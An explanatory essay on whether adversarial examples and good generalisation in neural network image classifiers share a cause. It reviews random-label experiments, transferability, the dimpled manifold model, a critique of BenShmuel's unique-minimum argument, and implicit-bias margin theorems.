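# Do adversarial examples and good generalisation in neural networks share a cause?

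## The two facts to be explained, and what a common cause would mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers often use these networks as classifiers, which take an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and return a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Trained classifiers have two well-documented properties. They generalise, meaning that they usually label new inputs correctly if those inputs come from the same source as the training data. They also mislabel inputs that somebody has deliberately changed slightly, often by too little for a person to notice. These inputs are called adversarial examples. Some researchers think that both properties have the same cause. To judge whether they are right, we need to know what training does to the weights and what it leaves undetermined.

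### Why fitting the training data explains so little

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With two classes, the last layer can return a single score whose sign decides the label. The inputs at which the label switches form the decision boundary.

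Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. If the correct label y is +1 or −1 and the network's score is s, the widely used logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)). A score of 2 gives a loss of about 0.13 when the correct label is +1 and about 2.13 when it is −1. The training loss L(θ) is the average over all training examples, where θ stands for all the network's weights. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeats one step many times: new θ = old θ − η∇L(old θ). The gradient ∇L points in the direction of fastest increase in the loss, and η is a small step size. In practice, engineers mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time.

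This procedure uses no new data, so its success on new data needs explaining. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the classical explanation. If an algorithm can return only a limited enough class of functions, then with high probability every function in the class makes errors about as often on new data as on the training sample. This explanation does not obviously apply to modern networks, because they are overparameterised, meaning that they have more weights than they need to fit the training data. But it might still apply if gradient descent reaches only a small, well-behaved part of what the network could express.

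Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested that hope by training the same kinds of network on true labels and on random ones, which left no relationship between image and label to learn. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. One network had 1,649,402 weights, or about 33 for each training image. With no extra measures against overfitting, it fitted 100% of the true labels and, in a separate run, 100% of the random ones. On new images, it was right 85.75% of the time after training on true labels and 9.78% of the time after training on random labels, which is about the rate expected from guessing. On ImageNet, which has well over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

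They also proved that even a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any desired outputs on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction uses d weights to project each input to a different point on a line, and n more to place one neuron's threshold just below each point. Each neuron responds only to points above its threshold, so the remaining n weights, on the outputs, can be found one at a time, from the lowest point up. For CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the network in the experiment had.

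The same architecture and training algorithm fitted both the true and the random labels perfectly, but the network generalised only when trained on the true ones. A perfect fit therefore cannot be what makes a network generalise. The ease of reaching that fit cannot be the cause either, since training on random labels took only a little longer. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the reasons optimisation is easy must differ from the reasons networks generalise. A popular candidate explanation for generalisation is implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others. Vardi (2022) writes in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that most solutions that fit the data do not generalise well, yet gradient methods seem to reach those that do. Researchers do not yet know exactly which kinds of solution these methods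 favour, or why that should help. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that current accounts call the favoured solutions "simple" without a theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to success on new data.

### Small changes, measured

Whether a change to an image is small depends on how one measures it. The two most common measures are the l2 norm and the l-infinity norm. The l2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes at every pixel. The l-infinity norm is the largest change at any single pixel. In a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels (784 in all), with brightness from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.01 gives an l-infinity size of 0.01 and an l2 size of 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. Changing one pixel by 0.28 gives the same l2 size, but an l-infinity size of 0.28. Limiting the size of a change therefore allows different attacks under each measure, and a network can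 resist the attacks allowed under one but not those allowed under the other.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a stated size. Evaluators cannot try every perturbation, so they usually run strong attacks and count the inputs still classified correctly, which can overstate robustness if the attacks miss perturbations that would cause errors. The benchmark *RobustBench* (2020) set the usual limits for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2. It uses a standard ensemble of four attacks and, by the count in *VanillaBench* (2026), lists 98 robust models for the l-infinity limit alone. Calling a network fragile means little without naming a perturbation size, because robust accuracy can change greatly with size. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports a classifier whose robust accuracy fell from 79.1%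 at 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, to 7.5% at 3/255 and 0.6% at 8/255.

### What Szegedy and colleagues found

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the smallest l2 change that would make the network return that label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. They repeatedly found changes that worked and were hard to see, both for networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and for large networks trained on photographs.

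They reported the size of a change as its l2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixels, so both changes in the example above would have size 0.01. On MNIST, adversarial changes of size about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable, still left about half of them correctly classified. The networks were therefore much more sensitive to adversarial changes than to random noise. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, describe this geometrically: the decision boundary lies far from a typical image in most random directions, but very close in a few directions.

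The most important finding for the question of a common cause is that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an example made for one network can also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues found that many examples made for one MNIST network also fooled networks with different architectures. They then split the training set into two halves of 30,000 images and trained networks on each. Examples made for a network trained on one half raised the error of a network trained on the other half more than random noise of the same size did, though the rates varied a good deal between pairs of networks. Networks trained on different halves had no training images in common, so whatever made them err together had to come from something else they shared, such as the source of the data, the training method or their general design.

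This made it harder to see how a network that generalises well can fail on images that look the same as the ones it gets right. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable and yet lie near almost every image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, objected that such scattered pockets would not explain why separate networks fail at the same places. They proposed instead that networks resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data. They argued that, because learning algorithms generalise, different training samples produce much the same classifier, with the same weak directions. This was already a common-cause argument, at least for generalisation and the transfer of adversarial examples between networks.

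### Three meanings of "the same minimum"

Such arguments often go on to claim that separate training runs end at the same point in the loss landscape, which is the training loss as a function of all the weights. A minimum is a weight setting from which no small change lowers the loss, and it is global if no setting has lower loss. "The same minimum" can mean the same weights, the same weights up to a parameter symmetry (a change of weights that leaves the network's function unchanged), or the same function on realistic inputs.

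A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is enough to distinguish them. The table lists each neuron's two incoming weights, followed by a semicolon and its one outgoing weight.

| Network | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score at (1, 0) | Score at (0, 1) | Score at (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0); 3 | (0, 2); −1 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| B | (0, 2); −1 | (1, 0); 3 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| C | (3, −2); 1 | (−3, 2); −1 | 3 | −2 | −3 |
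| Halfway from A to B | (0.5, 1); 1 | (0.5, 1); 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

B is A with its neurons swapped. The two are far apart as lists of numbers, but they compute the same score for every input, because the order in which the neurons' contributions are added doesn't matter. Neurons can be swapped in the same way at any minimum of any such network, and a wide layer can be reordered in a vast number of ways. ReLU networks have a second symmetry, which *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) discusses alongside the first. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten leaves the function unchanged.

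The last row shows why this matters for experiments. Suppose the training data are the point (1, 0) with label +1 and the point (0, 1) with label −1. A and B both classify the two points correctly, with an average logistic loss of about 0.09. The network halfway between them gets (0, 1) wrong, and its loss is about 1.22. A researcher who measured the loss along the straight line from A to B would find it much higher in between, and might conclude that training had found two different solutions, even though A and B compute the same function.

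If real inputs are never negative, as with pixel brightness, then A and C agree on every realistic input, because both compute 3 times the first number minus 2 times the second. But they give different outputs at (−1, 0), so no symmetry can turn one into the other. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) more generally distinguishes weight changes that preserve the function on all inputs from those that preserve it only on given data, or only on average over a distribution. This distinction matters for adversarial examples because a perturbed image may look ordinary even though the data source would almost never produce it. Two networks can therefore agree on all natural images and still have different weaknesses.

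Real networks can make nearly the same predictions with different weights. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small networks from different random starts on a two-class problem about elliptic curves. On average, two of them agreed on 99.2% of the test cases. Yet on the straight line between any two sets of weights, accuracy fell at some point to between 11% and 82%. Konda did not reorder the neurons before drawing the lines, so the weights differ but might still match up to a symmetry such as reordering. High accuracy explains much of the agreement, because each network was right about 99.1% of the time and two with unrelated mistakes would have agreed on roughly 98.2% of cases. By contrast, *Deep Ensembles* (2019) found that networks from different random starts had nearly perpendicular weight vectors and also differed in their predictions.

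### What a common-cause claim has to show

Training trivially causes both generalisation and fragility, so a common cause worth testing has to be more specific. It must be a single mechanism, with an explanation of how it makes a network right on new data and how it also puts errors close to those data. Changing that mechanism while holding the rest as fixed as possible should change both properties. If only fragility changes, the mechanism is a cause of fragility but not of generalisation.

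The random-label experiment shows that anything equally present in both runs, such as the architecture or the ability to reach zero training error, cannot explain generalisation by itself. It might still contribute in combination with the structure of real data, but anyone who claims this has to explain how.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, intervened on a possible cause of fragility. They studied superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap. They built toy networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 hidden units, and varied the amount of overlap by changing how rarely each feature occurred. Networks with more overlap were generally more vulnerable to adversarial examples. When they then trained the toy networks on adversarial examples, the overlap shrank. They had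 no way to set superposition directly in a realistic image network, so there they could run only the second test, with an indirect measure of overlap. These results are good evidence about what makes the toy networks fragile. Establishing a common cause would also require showing that reducing the overlap changes how well a network generalises, which their experiments did not measure.

There is no agreed explanation of adversarial examples, and Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, list several rival kinds. Four views matter most for the question of a common cause:

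- Training on natural data has one dominant minimum, so separate networks arrive at nearly the same decision boundary and share both its accuracy and its weak points; BenShmuel (2022), in *Meet You Halfway*, defends a version of this.
- Gradient descent has an implicit bias towards solutions that are accurate and fragile together, even where robust solutions exist.
- The data contain non-robust features, patterns that do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse, and networks become accurate partly by relying on them.
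- Fragility comes from the geometry of spaces with very many dimensions, where, in the argument that *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) summarises, most points of a class lie close to its edge; on this view learning is not the culprit, and the two facts need not share a cause at all.

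## The view that training has one dominant minimum

In 2014, the idea that separate training runs end with nearly the same decision boundary was a hypothesis about similar weights. By 2022, it had become the broader claim that natural data give training a single global minimum, and that good generalisation and shared adversarial examples both follow from it.

### Similar weights

Goodfellow and colleagues started from linear classifiers, where the link between weights and adversarial examples is easy to see. A linear classifier's score is the sum of each pixel's value times its weight. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, they lower the score most by darkening every pixel with a positive weight by ε and brightening every pixel with a negative weight by ε. The best attack therefore depends only on the signs of the weights. Classifiers with weights (3, −2) and (1, −5) have different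 boundaries, but the same change, (−ε, +ε), lowers both scores as far as possible.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave almost linearly because engineers choose components, such as ReLU, that are nearly linear and so easy to train. If networks trained for the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, that would explain both why they misclassify adversarial examples and why they often agree on the wrong label.

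To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep network and gave them to two shallow models. Softmax regression is a linear classifier for several classes. The RBF network is much less linear and makes confident predictions only for inputs close to a learned centre. On examples that both the deep network and the shallow model misclassified, softmax regression gave the deep network's wrong label 84.6% of the time and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Two models choosing at random among nine wrong classes would agree about 11% of the time. The linear model agreed more, as the hypothesis predicts, but the RBF network's agreement was also far above chance. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to a linear component in the RBF network, because its labels matched softmax regression's 53.6% of the time. That may be right, but it makes the RBF network a weaker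 nonlinear comparison. They accepted that their hypothesis did not explain all the shared mistakes.

This claim requires only that networks respond in similar ways to small changes to their inputs, which they could do from quite different minima. Near-linearity is also a candidate for a common cause, since it would make networks both easy to train and easy to fool. But Goodfellow and colleagues thought this fragility could be avoided. A network with a large enough hidden layer can represent a function that resists small changes, and they hoped that better optimisation methods would find such functions.

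### The dimpled manifold model

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reports the objection that linearity is not enough to explain adversarial examples, along with a rival idea, that they exist because the decision boundary runs close to the data manifold. A manifold is a smooth, possibly curved surface. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and realistic images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, often ten to a hundred times fewer.

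Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, built a detailed account on this idea. In a simple case, the manifold is a flat horizontal sheet in three-dimensional space, with clusters of red and blue training points arranged on it like the squares of a chessboard. When Shamir and colleagues trained a network on data like these, the decision boundary lay almost flat along the sheet, dipping just below the red clusters and rising just above the blue ones, although vertical walls would also have separated the colours. They propose that training generally has two phases. In a fast "clinging" phase the boundary moves close to the manifold, and in a slower "dimpling" phase it bends to the correct side of each training point.

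If this is right, an adversarial example is an image moved a tiny distance off the sheet and through the nearest dimple. The change looks like noise because it is nearly perpendicular to every direction in which real images differ. On this account, a score that changes steeply in the perpendicular direction makes training easier, because shallow dimples are enough to fit the training points, but it also makes the network fragile, because the boundary stays very near those points. Shamir and colleagues suggest that gentle bends may also help with generalisation, because one wide dimple can cover several training points and the unseen images between them.

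The geometry can also explain why, in one experiment, a network trained only on adversarial images with the wrong labels still classified many ordinary test images correctly. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below the cats and ε above the other class. The attack moves each cat down by 2ε, and the experimenter relabels it as the other class. A second network must put its boundary above the moved cats. If it also leaves a gap of ε, its boundary is ε below the original cats, where the first network had it.

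The explanation is neat, but the direct evidence for it is weaker. In a CIFAR-10 network, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated, as expected from the two phases. But the distance was already small before training, since even a random boundary tends to pass near the data in a space with many dimensions.

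Shamir and colleagues also found that adversarial perturbations were mostly perpendicular to the manifold, but this does little to distinguish them from random noise, which is mostly perpendicular too. If the manifold has k of the n available dimensions, a random vector's perpendicular part is about √((n − k)/k) times as long as its part along the manifold. That ratio is 3 when k is a tenth of n and nearly 10 when k is a hundredth. More interestingly, the small part of the adversarial perturbations that lay along the manifold often made visual sense. In one attack that turned an 8 into a 2, it darkened the strokes that closed the two loops.

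Later work supports part of the model. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed et al. (2023) proved that when the data lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, standard gradient methods leave two-layer ReLU networks with large gradients perpendicular to that subspace. This makes the networks vulnerable to small l2 attacks in those directions. They also proved that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, can make the networks more robust.

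Each training step changes a first-layer neuron's incoming weights by some combination of the training inputs. If all the inputs lie in a flat subspace, every change lies in it too, and the perpendicular part of the weights keeps its random starting value. This is a problem for a theory of shared weaknesses. The perpendicular parts would be unrelated in two networks with independent random starts, so there would be no particular reason to expect a perpendicular change to an input that fooled one network to fool the other. Real images lie near a curved surface, though, so training may shape more of the weights than it does in the flat case.

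Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied the gap between the number of dimensions in the data and in the input space. They proved that, for two-layer ReLU networks, this gap makes a network more vulnerable to changes that move inputs off the data manifold but does not affect its generalisation to new data from the same source. In that setting, the gap is therefore not a shared cause of adversarial examples and good generalisation.

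More recent measurements give the dimpled model mixed support. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the direction in which the boundary was closest to each image, then for the closest direction perpendicular to that one, and so on. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, so the boundary is close to an image throughout a large subspace. This result is consistent with a boundary that runs alongside the manifold, but also with the broad adversarial regions that Goodfellow and colleagues described.

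Results for adversarial training, which is training on adversarial examples with their correct labels, fit less well. Shamir and colleagues expected it to deepen the dimples and force the boundary into sharper turns. Paiton and colleagues found that it moved the boundary further from the images, as deeper dimples would, but also made the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of ordinary test images. They also found that distance and curvature depended much more on the training method than on the architecture or test accuracy. This gives some support to the idea that ordinary training produces one typical kind of boundary, but weaker support to the idea that it produces one shared boundary, since two boundaries can be equally close to an image in different directions.

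Shamir and colleagues left transfer as their main open problem, but hoped the common shape of the image manifold would help explain it.

### BenShmuel's argument

A year later, one of the three offered an explanation. BenShmuel considers two classes, measures distance in l2, and starts with a classifier f that labels all s training points correctly. For each training point x_i, BenShmuel calls the nearest point on f's decision boundary the projection of x_i, and the arrow from x_i to it the projection vector, written here as p_f(x_i). Going slightly past the boundary in this direction changes the label.

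Now move every training point to its projection and keep the old labels. Could another classifier g separate the moved points by using the same differences again? More exactly, g must label the moved points correctly, and its projection vector at each one must be α_i × p_f(x_i), for some α_i between 0 and 1. BenShmuel defines the *global difference* of f as

φ(f) = s − max over g of (α_1 + α_2 + … + α_s)

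If some g can repeat every projection vector at full length, every α_i is 1 and φ is 0, which means that moving the points to f's boundary has removed none of the difference between the classes. If no classifier can separate the moved points, BenShmuel counts every α_i as 0, and φ reaches its maximum of s.

For example, one class could be a single point at (−1, 0) and the other a single point at (1, 0). The vertical line x = 0 separates them. Projecting them onto it moves both to the origin, where no classifier can tell them apart, so φ = 2. The curve y = 0.1 sin(πx/2) also separates them, passing 0.1 below the left point and 0.1 above the right one. Projecting them onto this curve moves them to (−1, −0.1) and (1, 0.1). A curve twice as tall separates the moved points and gives exactly the same projection vectors, so φ = 0.

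BenShmuel claims that training aims for the largest possible φ, within the limits of what the architecture can express. Where several classifiers tie, it prefers the one with the largest product of distances from the training points to the boundary. The rest of the argument is a chain:

1. Natural images do not form a *symmetrical dataset*, meaning one whose best classifiers leave points with several equally near places on the boundary. BenShmuel assumes this because backgrounds and other natural properties are unlikely to line up so neatly.
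2. Without such symmetry there is one global minimum. Any other minimum gives an inferior solution and is unlikely to attract training.
3. Networks with different architectures and random starts therefore learn similar decision boundaries, though details may differ from region to region.
4. The same small change carries an image across similar boundaries, so adversarial examples transfer.

BenShmuel attributes generalisation to the same best classifier. Because no α_i can exceed 1, no single training point can contribute much to the total. BenShmuel infers that the boundary has to use differences shared by a large fraction of the data, which new images from the same source will usually show too. On this account, overfitting begins only when training has used up the shared differences and the boundary starts to bend around outliers, so an overfitted network has learned the general solution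 and then added these bends to it.

This view explains more than the dimpled model did. If it were correct, one mechanism would both make networks accurate on new data and determine the directions in which every network is weak. BenShmuel thinks the whole dataset determines the direction of an adversarial change, so distant images can matter as much as near ones. A common informal explanation is instead that the change moves an image towards nearby training images of the other class.

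However, BenShmuel is inconsistent about whether training maximises or minimises φ. The definition has training maximise φ, but the wavy curve in the two-point example, which is a small version of a dimpled boundary, has the lowest possible φ. A network that maximised φ would therefore avoid the shape that Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel had described the year before. In the discussion of generalisation and in the appendix, BenShmuel instead says that training makes the α_i large and φ small, which would favour the wavy curve over the straight line. BenShmuel needs to use one sign throughout, because the sign determines which boundary counts as best.

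The account of generalisation also depends heavily on BenShmuel's assumption that the training set represents the two classes well. One can compute φ for any labelled training set, including one with random labels, and nothing in the formula refers to new data. The assumption is reasonable and rules out the random-label case, but it doesn't explain how training would tell shared differences from accidental ones.

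### From similar boundaries to transfer

For the last step in the argument, from similar boundaries to transfer, BenShmuel relies on *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), which measured the boundaries of different models and found them close together. That step is plausible, but the reverse inference, from transfer to similar boundaries, is much weaker. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) points out that whether one adversarial example transfers depends only on where the second network's boundary lies relative to the original image and the altered one. The two networks' boundaries could differ almost everywhere else. We would therefore expect frequent transfer if training had a single dominant minimum, but observing it is poor evidence that there is one.

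Tramèr and colleagues also built a case in which transfer fails. They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels in every image, giving them opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. A quadratic classifier can tell the digits apart by the sign of the two pixels' product, but a linear one cannot use this pattern. Both models remained vulnerable to adversarial examples, but those that fooled one no longer fooled the other.

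BenShmuel could reply that the linear model cannot express the best solution, and the argument allows for such limits. But if each kind of model has its own best boundary, the uniqueness of the minimum no longer explains why adversarial examples transfer between architectures. Transfer would depend instead on those boundaries happening to be similar.

### A symmetrical dataset

The XOR pattern shows what BenShmuel means by symmetry. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are in one class and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are in the other, so the class depends on whether the two coordinates have the same sign. The two axes, where xy = 0, form a boundary that separates the classes. The point (1, 1) is at distance 1 from both axes, so its projection onto the boundary could be (1, 0) or (0, 1). Each of the other three points also has two possible projections, which makes 16 possible sets of projections for one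 classifier.

No boundary has a larger product of distances. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are 2 apart and the boundary must pass between them, so their distances to it add up to at most 2 and multiply to at most 1. The same bound holds for the other two points. If all four points project vertically, points from opposite classes land on the same point, and φ has its maximum value of 4.

Symmetry in this sense does not by itself prevent transfer. Moving (1, 1) to just below the horizontal axis fools every network whose boundary is xy = 0, even if an attack on one of those networks crossed the vertical axis instead. Transfer would fail only if the networks learned different boundaries.

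This kind of symmetry is also easy to destroy. Stretching the four points to (±1, ±1.01) makes the vertical axis the nearer one for all of them, which removes the ties, so the dataset is no longer symmetrical in this sense. Exact ties should be extremely rare among real images, so BenShmuel is probably right that natural datasets are not symmetrical. But that makes the first step of the argument nearly trivial, so the argument depends on the next step, that data without symmetry have only one best solution.

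### Does a unique minimum follow?

Training cannot have one dominant minimum in the space of weights, because parameter symmetries turn any minimum into many. The claim has to be about decision boundaries, and BenShmuel's appendix offers a proof for that case. BenShmuel considers two best classifiers, f and g, whose projection vectors are at right angles at every training point, and argues that such a pair can exist only if the dataset is symmetrical.

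Even a correct proof of this would not establish that the best classifier is unique. Two best classifiers could still have projection vectors 60 degrees apart, or at right angles at every training point except one, and nothing in the appendix rules this out.

The proof also has a gap. BenShmuel supposes that the dataset is not symmetrical and constructs a third classifier, h, whose projection vector at each point is the average of the other two, ½(p_f + p_g), to show that h has a larger product of distances than f or g, so neither can be the best. But the calculation replaces the length of a sum with the sum of the lengths, and these differ for perpendicular vectors. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (½, ½), which has length 0.71, not 1. If f and g were both at distance 1 from each of four training points, in perpendicular directions, their products would be 1 and the product for h would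 be a quarter.

The average of two perpendicular vectors of lengths a and b has length ½√(a² + b²). Since f and g have equal products, h has a larger product only if the product of these average lengths across the points exceeds the product of the values of √(ab). At any single point, the average is longer than √(ab) only when one vector is more than 3.73 times as long as the other. BenShmuel gives no reason to expect such unequal distances.

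BenShmuel suggests improving h by lengthening the averaged vectors, using a factor larger than ½. This works in simple cases. For example, suppose the points (−1, −1) and (1, 1) have opposite labels. The boundaries x = 0 and y = 0 are both at distance 1 from each point. Doubling the averaged vectors gives (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which take both points to the origin. The diagonal x + y = 0 has exactly these projection vectors, and it is 1.41 from each point, farther than either original boundary.

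With many training points, lengthening the vectors also requires a boundary that passes through the tip of every lengthened vector, comes no closer to any training point anywhere else, and still separates the classes. BenShmuel does not show that such a boundary exists. In the XOR example, averaging the horizontal and vertical projection vectors and then lengthening the result to more than 1 would require a boundary more than 1 away from all four points, which is impossible. That dataset is symmetrical, so it is not a counterexample to the claim itself, but it shows that the lengthening step is not always possible.

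A larger gap is that nothing so far connects φ to training. Gradient descent lowers the training loss, which does not include φ, and BenShmuel does not derive one from the other. Even if every natural dataset had exactly one classifier with the largest φ, we would still need a reason to think gradient descent finds it.

### The experiments

BenShmuel offers experiments rather than a derivation. Each experiment starts by training a randomly initialised network on two classes of images, then moves every training image to its projection on the network's decision boundary. A new randomly initialised network trains on the moved images, and the cycle repeats. After each round, BenShmuel measured the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other class.

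The main runs used 400 MNIST images of 3s and 5s, 200 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles, and 100 ImageNet images of goldfish and white sharks. Others used different pairs, such as cats and dogs. In all the runs, the average distance tended to fall from round to round, most sharply in the early rounds. BenShmuel takes the steady decline as a sign that projection removes real differences between the classes, and the large early falls as a sign that training uses the biggest differences first.

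Much simpler explanations would also fit. Moving points straight onto a flat boundary can never increase the distance between any two of them, so repeating the procedure with linear classifiers could only reduce the average distance or leave it unchanged, whether or not the classifiers maximised φ. A process that removed the same fraction of the remaining distance each time would also produce larger falls early on.

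A purely dimpled boundary would push the classes slightly apart, as the wavy curve does in the two-point example, where the distance grows from 2 to 2.01. The steady decline in the results therefore suggests that the shortest route to a real network's boundary leads at least partly towards the other class. But this finding holds for each network separately and doesn't show that different networks have the same boundary.

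BenShmuel acknowledges several limitations. Euclidean distance is only a stand-in for the difference between two distributions. The decline is an overall trend, which a particular round may not follow because of quirks in the data, numerical errors or the limits of the network. Training to only 90% accuracy may leave the boundary short of the best one. The theory assumes that the random start is not unusually close to some other solution and that the boundary does not change direction sharply near the training points.

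The most important limitation, which BenShmuel does not list, is that no experiment compares the boundaries of two networks trained on the same images or checks whether an adversarial example made for one network fools another. A direct test would be to train several networks from different random starts, find each one's projection vector at the same images, and see whether the vectors point the same way.

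## The view that gradient descent prefers accurate but fragile solutions

Whereas BenShmuel started by defining the best boundary, other researchers asked which solutions the training algorithm can reach. For simple networks and certain kinds of data, they proved that an idealised form of gradient descent reaches only solutions that are accurate on new data but easy to fool, even though robust solutions exist. A result like this could explain good generalisation and adversarial examples by a common cause, without assuming that training has a single minimum.

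### What happens after a network fits its data

The proofs use a theorem about the late stage of training in homogeneous networks. In these networks, multiplying all the weights by a positive number α multiplies every score by α^L, for some fixed L. A two-layer ReLU network has L = 2, so doubling its weights quadruples its scores. This scaling does not change the signs of the scores, so the decision boundary depends only on the direction of the weight vector θ, or the proportions between the weights.

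Once such a network classifies every training point correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the logistic loss, so no weights that fit the data are a minimum of the loss. The weights keep growing during training, and only their direction can converge.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) worked out which directions training can end in. They studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, on homogeneous ReLU networks with the logistic loss or the exponential loss e^(−ys). Suppose the training loss at some moment is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training point correctly. With n training points and the logistic loss, an average below 0.69/n is enough, because a single mistake costs at least log 2 ≈ 0.69. From then on, the loss goes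 to zero, the length of the weight vector goes to infinity, and its direction converges to that of a KKT point of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i s(x_i; θ) ≥ 1 for every training point x_i

Here s(x_i; θ) is the network's score for x_i, and y_i is the correct label. The goal is to find the smallest weights that give every training point a score at least 1 away from zero on the correct side. This is equivalent to fixing the length of the weights and maximising the margin, which is the lowest correct-side score among the training points.

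A KKT point (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) meets the first-order conditions for solving a constrained problem, much as a point with zero gradient meets the first-order condition for an ordinary minimum. Vardi stresses that a KKT point need not solve the margin problem, even locally. But the conditions still say a lot about the weights. They require that

θ = λ_1 y_1 ∇s(x_1; θ) + … + λ_n y_n ∇s(x_n; θ)

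where no λ_i is negative, and λ_i is zero for any point whose correct-side score is more than 1. In a two-layer network, each neuron's incoming weights must then be a weighted sum of the training inputs that activate it. Roughly, this happens because a point's pull on the weights shrinks exponentially as its score grows, so the lowest-scoring points end up determining the direction.

The theorem also separates this view from the dimpled manifold model. Melamed et al. traced fragility to the part of the weights perpendicular to the span of the training data, but in the limit this part becomes negligible relative to the rest of the weights, which keep growing. Any fragility that remains at a KKT point must therefore involve directions within that span.

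### A margin in weights is not a distance between inputs

Lyu and Li suggested that longer training might make networks more robust, since margins and robustness are closely related. This reasoning holds for a linear classifier with weight vector w and no constant term, because an input's distance from the boundary is the size of its score divided by ‖w‖. The smallest weights that give every training point a score of at least 1 therefore also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training point.

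In a network with a hidden layer, ‖θ‖ combines the weights of both layers and all the neurons, so it no longer measures how steeply the score changes near a particular input. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example in which smaller weights make a network much less robust. The training set has d points, and the i-th point has √d as its i-th coordinate and zero everywhere else. Half the points are labelled positive and half negative. Both networks in the table have one neuron for each training point, with an outgoing weight equal to that point's label. They differ in their incoming weights and in the bias, a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum before applying ReLU. The last two columns are for d = 10,000, and the squared norm is the lowest achievable by rescaling each neuron without changing the function.

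| Network | Incoming weights of neuron j | Bias | Squared weight norm per neuron | Size of change that flips a training point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 2x_j/d | −1 | about 2 | at least 50 |
| Fragile | x_j/d | 0 | 0.02 | 2.83 is enough |

Both networks give every training point a score of exactly +1 or −1. In the robust network, the bias keeps each neuron inactive until the input is halfway towards that neuron's point. A change shorter than 50 can affect only one neuron, which is too little to flip the label. But the biases add to the weight norm, so the margin problem favours the network without them.

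In the fragile network, every training point sits exactly at the threshold of the other 9,999 neurons. Raising each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to negative points by 0.04 moves a positive point a distance of 0.04 × √5,000 ≈ 2.83. Each negative neuron's output rises by 0.0004, and together these increases lower the score by 2, from 1 to −1.

### One perturbation for every training point

The example compares two networks that Vardi and colleagues chose by hand. Their theorem covers every KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network of any width, provided the training points are nearly orthogonal.

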